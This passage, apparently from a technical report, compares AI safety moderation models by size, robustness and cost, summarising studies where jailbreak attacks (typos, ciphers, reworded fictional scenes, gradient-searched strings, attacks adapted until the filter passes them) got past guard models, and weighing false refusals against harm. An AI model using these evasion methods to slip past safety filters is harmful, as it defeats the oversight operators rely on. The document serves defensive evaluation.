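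This result is impressive for a model with under a billion parameters. But a moderator can block nearly everything in an unfamiliar domain by treating unfamiliar text as suspicious, and Cao and colleagues report only attack success rates for these tasks, which don't rule this out. WARD flagged about 0.3% of harmless steps in ordinary web browsing, but it was trained on web pages. The researchers also didn't test earlier versions of WARD on these tasks, so it's unclear how much the adversarial stage contributed.

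One attack that WARD missed suggests a limit to what training can do. A user had asked an agent to list cheap second-hand bikes in Berlin, and the attacker added a "Smart Search" box with ten invented listings to the page. An agent that trusted the box would return false results. The box contained no suspicious instructions and looked like a feature of many shopping sites. Cao and colleagues expect that training WARD to flag such boxes would also make it flag real ones. A larger moderator would have the same problem if nothing on the page reveals that the listings are false.

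### Equal data or equal robustness

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data, and the larger ones caught more jailbreaks. This seems to suggest that size makes a classifier robust. But if larger classifiers learn more from each example, they should do better in this comparison even if a small one could catch up with more examples.

Howe and colleagues' tests without adversarial training isolate the effect of size and show that increasing it does not reliably improve robustness. Their adversarial training runs and Canale's exponent measure what it takes to bring models of different sizes to the same robustness, though the training schedule varied too. Cao and colleagues isolate the effect of adversarial training by adding it to a model of fixed size. None of these researchers had people attack small and large moderators after training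 both to the same level.

An operator's choice between a larger moderator and more adversarial training may depend on how it gets the attacks it trains on. If it has a program that produces strong attacks cheaply, it can make up for a moderator's small size with more rounds of training. An operator that relies on experts to find each new jailbreak will have few examples, so it may do better to pay for a larger moderator that learns more from them.

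## How released guard models of different sizes fare under attack

An operator that doesn't train its own moderation model has to choose a released one, which it can download or rent. Several teams have tested these models against the same attacks. Some companies release a model in two or three sizes, so the results give a rough idea of how much robustness the extra parameters add.

### Fifteen moderators, four of them in two sizes

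Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 moderators with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on 100 plainly harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. They altered the prompts with typos, disguised keywords, ciphers and euphemisms, or wrapped them in a template, a fictional scene or a piece of code. Every moderator received the same altered prompts. The only adaptive attack was a gradient attack, which used each moderator's internals to search for a short string that would make that moderator pass the prompt.

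The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that the smaller and larger versions of each moderator missed. Where an attack had several variants, a prompt counts as missed if the moderator failed to catch it under any of them.

| Attack | Granite Guardian 3 (2B, 8B) | Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B, 8B) | Llama Guard 3 (1B, 8B) | ShieldGemma (2B, 9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 26, 28 |
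| Typos | 0, 2 | 1, 5 | 44, 20 | 56, 48 |
| Euphemisms | 3, 7 | 9, 6 | 34, 32 | 51, 49 |
| Fictional scene, reworded | 98, 29 | 51, 52 | 100, 68 | 87, 80 |
| Code | 84, 74 | 100, 100 | 38, 87 | 100, 93 |
| Gradient, one token | 41, 32 | 8, 13 | 44, 54 | 53, 61 |
| Gradient, two tokens | 98, 77 | 40, 56 | 88, 95 | 77, 87 |

The larger version did worse against the gradient attack in three of the four pairs. With only 100 prompts, most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, so they are better evidence that size didn't help than that it hurt. With four added tokens, the attack fooled each of the 15 moderators at least 81% of the time.

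The large version of Llama Guard 3 did better than the small one against typos and the reworded fictional scene. The small version flagged almost anything that looked like code, which makes it seem far better against code attacks than it is. In four of the eight variants it flagged every harmless prompt, while the large version never flagged more than 2% of them.

Granite Guardian caught nearly every harmful prompt with typos or disguised keywords, but one kind of disguise made it flag more than 90% of harmless prompts too. All four versions also caught almost everything in the original wording of a published attack that uses a fictional scene. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the scene, the smaller Granite Guardian 3 missed 98% of the harmful prompts and the larger one missed 29%. In the next release, the two sizes did equally well. Bassani and Sanchez suspect that the models had seen the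 original wording in training.

### When a small moderator wins by flagging at random

In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 moderators on more than 100,000 examples based on over 150 policy documents from fields such as finance, law and cybersecurity. They conclude that a larger moderator isn't always better. Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 48.5 with 1 billion parameters and 42.3 with 8 billion, and Granite Guardian had 77.4 with 3 billion and 74.9 with 5 billion.

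The Llama Guard result is weak evidence for this conclusion. Half of the examples were harmful, so a moderator that flagged half of them at random would get an F1 of about 50. The small version had a recall of 44% to 53% and an F1 of 46 to 52 in every field, which is close to what random flagging would give. The large version flagged fewer examples, and its flags were usually correct. In cybersecurity, its recall was 70%, and its F1 implies that about 98% of its flags were correct, compared with about 50% for the small version.

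Kang and colleagues left ShieldGemma out of the size comparison because both versions did badly. But the 9-billion-parameter version beat the 2-billion-parameter one in every field, with an average F1 of about 22 compared with 7.

Differences in training can matter much more than these differences in size. Meta's first Llama Guard and Nvidia's Aegis Defensive are both based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but their average F1 scores on this dataset were about 26 and 70, respectively.

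The team also attacked the five best moderators by adding misleading text to harmful examples that all five had caught, and refining that text automatically using feedback from models. The attack succeeded in 20% of cases against WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, 68% against Aegis Defensive and 78% against MDJudge 2. It succeeded in 65% against LLM Guard, which uses OpenAI's much more general GPT-4o. The rate was highest, at 93%, against the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, one of the most accurate moderators on ordinary examples. The test included no moderator in two sizes, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

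### What each step in size adds

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard allows a cleaner comparison. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba released it in three sizes (0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters) and built a shared training set of about 1.19 million examples. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Controversial text counts as harmful in strict mode and harmless in loose mode.

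The table compares adjacent sizes on tests without an adaptive attacker. The multilingual scores come from *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing moderator.

| Moderator | Parameters | Test | Smaller | Larger | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, better mode | 0.6B to 4B | English prompts | 88.1 | 89.3 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, better mode | 4B to 8B | English prompts | 89.3 | 90.0 | +0.7 |
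| Qwen3Guard, loose | 0.6B to 4B | Multilingual | 82.6 | 86.8 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 4B to 8B | Multilingual | 86.8 | 87.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 0.6B to 4B | Multilingual | 79.9 | 79.6 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 4B to 8B | Multilingual | 79.6 | 78.9 | −0.7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B to 8B | Multilingual | 83.6 | 88.4 | +4.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 9B to 27B | English prompts | 70.4 | 70.0 | −0.4 |
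| ShieldGemma | 9B to 27B | English answers | 62.2 | 65.9 | +3.7 |

Most of Qwen3Guard's gain comes from the first increase in model size, and doubling the parameters after that adds less than a point. On the same multilingual test, the largest of the three versions performs best in loose mode but worst in strict mode. Comparing sizes in only one mode can therefore mislead, even when the models share their training data.

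Moving from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters seems to help more when the text is disguised. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents another competing moderator, tested the two smaller versions of Qwen3Guard on ordinary, disguised and injected prompts. On one standard test of ordinary prompts, their F1 scores were 85 and 86. On disguised prompts, the 0.6-billion version missed 21% of the harmful ones and flagged 12% of the harmless ones, while the 4-billion version missed 18% and flagged 4%. On English prompt injections, recall was 73% for the smaller version and 83% for the larger.

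The larger version made fewer false positives and fewer false negatives on the disguised prompts, so a different threshold can't explain its lead. The developers also had no obvious reason to favour one size of a competitor's model. This comparison is the best evidence among released moderators that extra parameters help with disguised prompts. But the attacks were static, meaning that nobody rewrote a prompt after the larger version caught it.

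A moderator's stability relative to others can also depend on whether it reviews prompts or answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents to the text under review, as a service does when it looks up material to answer a question. This changed 3% to 24% of verdicts on prompts, depending on the moderator. Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, was the least stable on prompts, and Llama Guard 3 was the most stable of the Llama Guards. On answers, that order reversed. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss moderator went from second most stable on prompts to least stable on answers.

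### Public prompts and newly written ones

A released moderator's training data may include the standard test prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for signs of this by testing ten moderators on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that he wrote for the study. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The reported drop was greater for the large Llama Guard 3 than for the small one (26.2 percentage points against 9.9), but smaller for the large ShieldGemma than for the small one (27.8 against 38.6).

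These drops are partly due to the smaller share of harmless prompts in the new set, 7% compared with about 38% in the public one. A moderator that passes nearly everything gets most harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls when fewer prompts are harmless, even if its recall stays the same.

Recall on harmful prompts gives a fairer comparison. The figures below are estimated from Young's published accuracies, assuming that each moderator flagged the ten new harmless prompts at the same rate as the other harmless ones. If that assumption is wrong, the estimates of recall on the new prompts are off by about seven percentage points at most.

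| Moderator | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 59% | 50% | 9 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 22% | 19% | 3 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 49% | 23% | 26 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 33% | 25% | 9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 50% | 49% | 2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 83% | 44% | 39 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 85% | 38% | 47 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8B | 49% | 19% | 30 |
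| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91% | 30% | 61 |

The large Llama Guard's drop in recall nearly disappears. In both families with two sizes of the same release, the smaller version's recall now drops more, but it also started higher and so had further to fall. The difference between the two Llama Guard sizes could be due to chance, since there are only 135 new harmful prompts. The moderators with the highest recall on public prompts dropped the most, regardless of size.

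Young suggests that training on public prompts may explain the drop, though he says he can't prove it. The new prompts were also subtler, and some were hardly attacks. In one, a customer wanted a refund after the deadline because of a death in the family. Another asked how a company would detect a disinformation campaign. It is reasonable for a moderator trained to stop weapons advice and abuse to pass both, so part of the drop reflects a disagreement about what a moderator should block.

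Young also reports that smaller moderators were more accurate overall than larger ones, by 59.9% to 48.4% for Llama Guard 3 and 62.4% to 54.7% for ShieldGemma. But about 65% of his prompts were harmful, so a program that flagged every prompt would have scored 64.7% and ranked fourth of the ten. The small Llama Guard flagged 36% of harmless prompts and the large one 3%, so they were operating at very different thresholds.

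ShieldGemma's two versions had similar false-positive rates, 6% and 4%, so the smaller one's lead looks more likely to be real. But the smaller version's accuracy varied from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the instructions, a much larger difference than the gap between the two sizes.

Young suggests considering Granite Guardian 3.2 and the small Llama Guard 3, the two moderators whose accuracy dropped least, for new attacks. Both flagged more than a third of harmless prompts. In about 11% of cases, Granite Guardian also answered the prompt instead of judging it, sometimes writing the harmful text itself.

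### Filters in front of a working chatbot

A moderator only needs to stop attacks that would also get past the guarded model. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore ran ten kinds of jailbreak against seven language models and checked which attempts each of six filters would have caught. They started from 417 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic.

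The first two columns of figures below cover only attempts that got a harmful answer from Mistral-7B, a small open model. They are calculated from the team's detailed results for four attacks and count only flags on the prompt. The first column pools these attempts across all four attacks.

| Filter | Successful attacks flagged | Lowest for any one attack | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
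| OpenAI's o3 | 99% | 98% | 14% |
| Llama Guard | 89% | 78% | 6% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 66% | 38% | 5% |
| InjecGuard | 65% | 27% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 53% | 2% | 12% |
| Prompt Guard | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Meta's small Prompt Guard stopped the attacks by blocking everything. The results cover only one size of it, so they don't show whether a larger version would do better. Among the filters that didn't block everything, the general-purpose reasoning model o3 caught the most attacks, but it flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts as Llama Guard. With a lower threshold, Llama Guard might have caught some of the remaining 11% of attacks.

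Llama Guard, InjecGuard and the Moderation API can be compared more directly because they flagged similar shares of harmless prompts. Llama Guard did much better on the attacks, although InjecGuard is designed to detect prompt injection rather than harmful requests in general. The harmless prompts were unusually hard, with questions about topics like the history of bombs, so false-positive rates on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

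Xin and colleagues conclude that filters stop most existing jailbreaks, but in their own small test, an attack adapted to the filter usually succeeded. The original automated attack on Mistral-7B succeeded 97.6% of the time without a filter and 28.4% with the OpenAI Moderation API in place. The team then changed the attack so that it kept revising its prompt until the answer also passed the filter. Its success rate rose to 88.3%, while the average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4.

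The filter reduced the attacker's success rate by about 71% when the attacker ignored it, but by less than 10% when the attacker took its verdict into account. All the filters in the table faced attackers who ignored them. The team ran the adaptive test against only one filter, so it is unknown whether Llama Guard or o3 would have kept more of its advantage.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

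None of these studies isolates the effect of size on robustness to adaptive attackers. Apart from the gradient attack, nearly all the tests that compared two sizes of a moderator used static prompts. Models from different companies also differ in training data and release date, and even two sizes of the same moderator may have been trained differently. A fair test would train several sizes of one model family on the same examples, including the same attacks, as researchers have done in controlled experiments with simpler classifiers.

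The test would then set each moderator's threshold so that they all flag the same share of harmless traffic. Kang and colleagues avoided measures based on scores because many rented moderators return only a verdict, but an operator can usually get a score from a model it has downloaded. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 10,000 harmless prompts produce only about ten false alarms, so a set of 100 is far too small to set the threshold. The harmless prompts should include typos, code and unusual formats. Otherwise, a moderator that treats anything unusual as an attack will seem robust.

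The harmful prompts should be new to every moderation model, and several people should agree that each prompt breaks the stated policy. Attackers should get the same number of attempts and the same feedback against each size of model. An attempt should count as a success only if it gets past the moderation model and the guarded model gives a useful harmful answer. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 15% one, researchers would need about 700 independent cases for each moderation model, seven times the number of harmful prompts that Bassani and Sanchez used.

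Attackers should also be free to choose a different method for each moderator. If they all have to use an attack that works best on small models, the large model will look stronger than it would if they had spent the same amount of time looking for weaknesses specific to it.

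## What each design costs the operator and when a stronger filter pays

An operator can work out what a larger moderator would cost even without a fair test of how much robustness it adds. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, averaging 1,000 tokens per prompt and 500 per answer. The guarded model has 100 billion active parameters and costs $10,000 a day to run, or one cent per request.

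The operator is considering five designs. Three use a single model to check all traffic, which could be a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder, a 3-billion-parameter guard or a large moderator. The other two use either the same guard or a probe to screen the traffic and escalate suspicious cases to the large moderator. The large moderator has 25 billion active parameters, so by the 2N rule, checking all traffic with it adds 25% to the computation, close to the 23.7% overhead that Anthropic estimated for its 2025 filters.

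| Design | Extra computation | Cost per day | Average delay | Refusals per day | Measured elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4B encoder | 0.4% | $40 | 0.1 s | 10,000 | Delay |
| 3B guard | 3% | $300 | 0.2 s | 10,000 | Nothing |
| Large moderator | 25% | $2,500 | 1 s | 380 | Refusal rate |
| 3B guard, then large moderator | 5.5% | $550 | 0.3 s | 360 | Escalation and refusal rates |
| Probe, then large moderator | 1.4% | $140 | 0.06 s | 500 | Escalation and refusal rates |

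Any figure not listed in the last column is an assumption or follows from one. The encoder's delay comes from *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025), which timed a small encoder at 0.07 to 0.13 seconds per exchange. The escalation rates of 10% and 5.5% and the last three refusal rates come from Anthropic's systems. The table assumes a 1% false-positive rate for the two small moderators, the rate at which Na's encoder caught 44.8% of harmful cases.

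The refusal counts don't show that small moderators block 20 times as many honest users. Anthropic's filters screen only for help with certain weapons, while a general moderator also covers hate speech, fraud and self-harm, which gives it more chances to make mistakes. The operator could also raise the encoder's threshold until it refused only 500 requests a day, but the encoder would then catch fewer attacks.

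The dollar figures for computation are probably too high, because a moderator mostly processes input, which costs less than generating output. *Amazon Bedrock*, AWS's price list for the models it hosts, puts output tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at six times the price of input tokens. At that ratio, each request to the guarded model costs as much as 4,000 input tokens, while the moderator processes only 1,500. The large moderator would then add about 9% to the bill instead of 25%, unless it also generated written reasoning.

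When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, it reported that safety reasoning by its moderation models had used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. At 16%, safety reasoning adds 19% to the compute used for everything else, although OpenAI doesn't specify what the total includes. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and a lot of safety reasoning, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks, so moderation's share of compute may be highest in a new product's first months.

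### Renting a moderator

An operator can also use a moderation service hosted by another company. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, but its rate limits could matter to a service that averages 12 requests per second. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026) is also free, detects jailbreaks and reads up to 128,000 tokens at a time. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* costs $0.10 per million tokens after the first two million each month.

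AWS and Microsoft charge per block of up to 1,000 characters. At about four characters per token, a million exchanges come to six million blocks. AWS charges $0.15 per 1,000 blocks for its content filter, and Microsoft charges $0.38, according to Turbo360, a third-party guide to Azure's costs.

AWS also rents out OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models. The costs below assume that each check includes a 500-token policy and 500 tokens of reasoning.

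| Service | List price | Cost for a million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Free | $0 |
| Mistral Moderation 2 | Free | $0 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral classifier, 8B | $0.04 per million tokens | $60 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral classifier, 3B | $0.10 per million tokens | $150 |
| Model Armor | $0.10 per million tokens | $150 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | $0.07 per million tokens read, $0.20 written | $240 |
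| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | $0.15 per million tokens read, $0.60 written | $600 |
| Bedrock content filter | $0.15 per 1,000 blocks | $900 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | $0.38 per 1,000 blocks | $2,280 |

A model's price doesn't reliably indicate its size. Mistral AI charges less than half as much for a classifier with 8 billion parameters as for one with 3 billion. The Bedrock content filter costs 50% more than a reasoning model with 120 billion parameters on the same text. Through its separate interface for individual checks, AWS charges $0.07 per 1,000 blocks for the content filter, plus $0.08 for detecting prompt attacks.

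Price is also a poor indicator of accuracy. The 120b version of gpt-oss-safeguard costs 2.5 times as much as the 20b version, although it uses only about 1.4 times as many active parameters per token (5.1 billion versus 3.6 billion, according to OpenAI). Both versions had an F1 of 82.9 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset. On ToxicChat, the 20b version scored slightly higher, 79.9 to 79.3. Both datasets are static, so these scores don't show whether the larger version would be harder to attack.

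How much a moderator adds to an operator's bill, in relative terms, depends on the model it guards. At AWS's prices, a million of these exchanges would cost $22,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but $880 with GPT-5.6 Luna. The $900 content filter would add about 4% to the first bill and roughly double the second. A company that chose a cheap chatbot to save money therefore has more reason to look for a cheap moderator.

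Basic filtering has become much cheaper. Microsoft launched its service at $0.75 per 1,000 blocks (Zarfati, *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*, 2023), about twice the price that Turbo360 gives. AWS announced an 80% cut in the price of content filters (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024). Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation* (2024) cost $0.10 per million tokens, and its successor is free.

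OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, but OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind it and warns that operators may have to recalibrate rules that depend on its scores. The endpoint's 13 harm categories are fixed, and none is specific to biological or chemical weapons.

### Waiting for the verdict

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes a guardrail as "a tax on every request", because it adds cost and delay without giving users a feature they asked for. Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with Nvidia, whose moderators were among those tested. It sent one request at a time and ran almost all the moderators on its own servers. The results therefore exclude queueing delay, and they include network delay only for OpenAI's hosted endpoint. An operator would have to repeat the test under its own peak traffic to measure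 those delays.

A service can hide the delay of a prompt check by running it while the guarded model starts work. The delay of an answer check is harder to hide because OpenAI's endpoint returns its scores only after the answer is complete, even when the application shows the answer as the model writes it.

In Abdulkadir's tests, a 7-billion-parameter model took about 7 to 9 seconds to write an answer of up to 256 tokens. The filter took about 0.1 seconds to check it, adding about 1% to the total time. But if the operator withheld the answer until the check finished, users would wait about eight seconds for the first word.

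OpenAI sometimes runs its safety reasoning asynchronously, so the user gets the answer before the verdict and OpenAI can intervene afterwards. This can stop someone who needs a long series of answers, because OpenAI can ban the account partway through. It does little good if the first answer is enough to cause the harm.

### False alarms, reviewers and lost customers

False alarms can cost the operator more than computation does. A service with a million requests a day would refuse 3,800 of them at a refusal rate of 0.38%, and 500 at a rate of 0.05%.

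Few of those refusals would stop an attack. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, the service receives ten a day, and a moderator with 90% recall flags nine of them. With about 500 false alarms a day, fewer than 2% of its flags are correct, and with 3,800, about 0.2% are.

According to Artificial Analysis, about 7% of the messages in ToxicChat are toxic. At that share, a filter with the same recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05% would be right about more than 99% of the messages it flags.

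Suppose a reviewer spends two minutes on each flag and costs $30 an hour, so each review costs $1. At the lower refusal rate, review takes 17 hours and costs $509 a day. At the higher rate, it takes 127 hours and costs $3,809 a day, more than running the large moderator on all traffic.

These wages are assumptions, but even the software for human review can cost more than an automated check. AWS charges $0.21 per completed task when a customer's own staff evaluate a model's answers. That fee is for a different kind of review and excludes wages, yet it is 350 times what gpt-oss-safeguard-120b costs per exchange in the table above. Reviewers would have less work if they checked only accounts with several flags instead of every flag.

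A wrong refusal can also cost the operator a customer. If one in 100 wrongly refused users leaves and the average customer is worth $100, each wrong refusal costs an average of $1 in lost business, or $2 with the review. Wrong refusals then cost $7,600 a day at a false-alarm rate of 0.38% and $1,000 at 0.05%. The $6,600 difference is more than twice the cost of the large moderator. A larger moderator could therefore pay for itself by wrongly refusing fewer users, even if it stopped no more attacks than a small one.

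The loss may be greater if the same people get most of the refusals. A user who gets one odd refusal a year will probably ignore it, but a toxicologist who gets one every day may cancel the subscription.

Artificial Analysis recommends permissive settings for consumer chat, social platforms and creative tools, where a few misses are tolerable and refusals annoy users. For clinical tools and child safety, it recommends restrictive settings, which catch more harm but also raise more false alarms.

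### A break-even rule

Whether a stronger filter is worth its price depends on the harm it prevents. It pays when

A × Δr × H > ΔC

A is the number of attacks per day, and Δr is the increase in the share of attacks the filter stops. H is the average harm from an attack that gets through. ΔC is the extra daily cost over all traffic, including computation, review and lost business.

Suppose a consumer chatbot faces ten attacks a day, and the 3-billion-parameter guard stops 60% of them while the large moderator stops 90% with the same number of false alarms. Switching to the large moderator stops three more attacks a day and costs an extra $2,200, so it pays only if the average attack does more than $733 of harm. Many attacks produce insults or information that anyone can find with a search engine. If the average harm is $50, the large moderator prevents another $150 of harm a day and isn't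 worth the extra cost.

A cascade breaks even at a much lower level of harm per attack. If the guard and large moderator together stop 85% of attacks, the operator spends an extra $250 to stop 2.5 more attacks, or $100 per attack. If each attack causes $50 of harm, the cascade would still cost more than it saves.

Screening with a probe costs $160 a day less than running the small guard on everything. If the probe design stops at least as many attacks and causes no more wrong refusals, the operator should choose it whatever the average harm. But at $2 each, 80 more wrong refusals a day, or 0.008% of traffic, would use up the saving, so the choice between these two designs depends more on their rates of wrong refusal than on their computing costs.

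### When one success could be a catastrophe

Suppose another service has the same traffic and costs, but its model can help someone make a biological weapon. It receives only one serious attack a day. Each successful attack has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an outbreak that does $100 billion of damage, so its expected harm is $100,000.

Each day, the large moderator would stop 0.3 more attacks than the small guard and prevent another $30,000 of expected harm, at an extra cost of $2,200. It would still be worth the money if it caused another 1,000 wrong refusals a day, which would raise the extra cost to $4,200. These assumptions imply only one outbreak in about 2,700 years with no filter at all, but an outbreak would do so much damage that preventing it can justify the expense.

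The result depends heavily on the chance that a successful attack leads to an outbreak, which nobody can measure. If that chance is below about one in 14 million, the large moderator is not worth its cost. Experts could easily disagree about which side of that threshold such a rare event falls on. They could also disagree about how much help the attacker would get from a competitor's model if this one refused.

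The operator and the public may also reach different conclusions from the same rule. A company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, however much damage an outbreak does, so its owners' expected loss from a successful attack is at most $1,000. The large moderator therefore saves them at most $300 a day, but costs $2,200 a day. A company that counts only its own losses would choose the weaker filter, even though the stronger one is worth far more to the public than it costs.

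These calculations treat each attack as a single attempt, but an attacker can try again. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 will almost certainly get past a filter that stops 60% of attempts, and has an 88% chance of getting past one that stops 90%. The stronger filter's advantage therefore falls from 30 percentage points for a single attempt to about 12 for 20 attempts.

Bans make the stronger filter more valuable. If the operator closes an account after five flagged attempts, the attacker has a 92% chance of getting past the weaker filter before the ban and a 41% chance of getting past the stronger one. The difference is now 51 percentage points. An attacker who can open new accounts gets more attempts, however. The operator would also need to pay for human review before closing accounts, because honest biologists may be flagged five times too.

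### Developers without access to activations

A small developer who rents a closed model can't use a probe, so they must choose between a separate moderator and the provider's own safeguards.

For that developer, renting usually costs less than hosting. At 1,000 exchanges a day of the same length, the Bedrock content filter would cost 90 cents a day. AWS charges about $165 to host a customer's own copy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for a full day. Hosting becomes cheaper than the content filter only above about 183,000 exchanges a day, provided one copy can handle that many. AWS stops charging for a copy after five minutes without traffic, but restarting it can take tens of seconds.

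Google's free allowance of two million tokens a month covers only about 1,300 of these exchanges, and Microsoft's 5,000 free text records a month cover about 830. Above those limits, the developer still pays little, so a lack of expertise is likely to be a greater constraint than the cost of computation. A team of three may have nobody who can test a moderator against attacks or review its flags every day.

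Open moderators reduce some of that work. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard to developers who have too few labelled examples to train a good classifier, since they can write a policy instead. TechInformed reports that the 20b version fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* lets developers choose among three levels of reasoning effort, so a service that can't tolerate long delays can shorten the reasoning.

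A developer who can't change the guarded model can still tune the safety instructions and filters around it. Abdulkadir turned each of four safety instructions on or off under three filter settings, which gave 48 configurations. An automated search found settings about as good as the best of the 48 in about an eighth of the time it took to test them all. The search ranked settings by a score with weights of 0.4 each for malware and jailbreak attacks, and 0.1 each for errors on harmless requests and delay. Abdulkadir chose these weights by hand, but a developer could base them on the break-even rule.

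Even with tuning, around 90% of the jailbreak prompts still succeeded in the filtered configurations. This figure is unreliable because Abdulkadir used the same classifier to block answers and to grade the results, and each test set had only 50 prompts. The experiment is better evidence that tuning can be quick than that the tuned system is safe.

Products that run their model on a phone or laptop have less memory and computing power. A 3-billion-parameter guard takes up about 6 gigabytes, compared with 0.8 for a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder. If the chatbot also has 3 billion parameters, the larger guard doubles the computation and drains the battery faster. A probe fits these limits well, and developers can read the activations of a model they ship. But escalating suspicious cases to a large moderator would require an internet connection and send private text to a server.

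When a filter runs on a user's device, the owner may be able to switch it off or test it thousands of times without risking a ban, so a stronger filter prevents little deliberate misuse. It can still protect people who aren't trying to get around it, such as a child who asks an innocent question and would otherwise get a disturbing answer.
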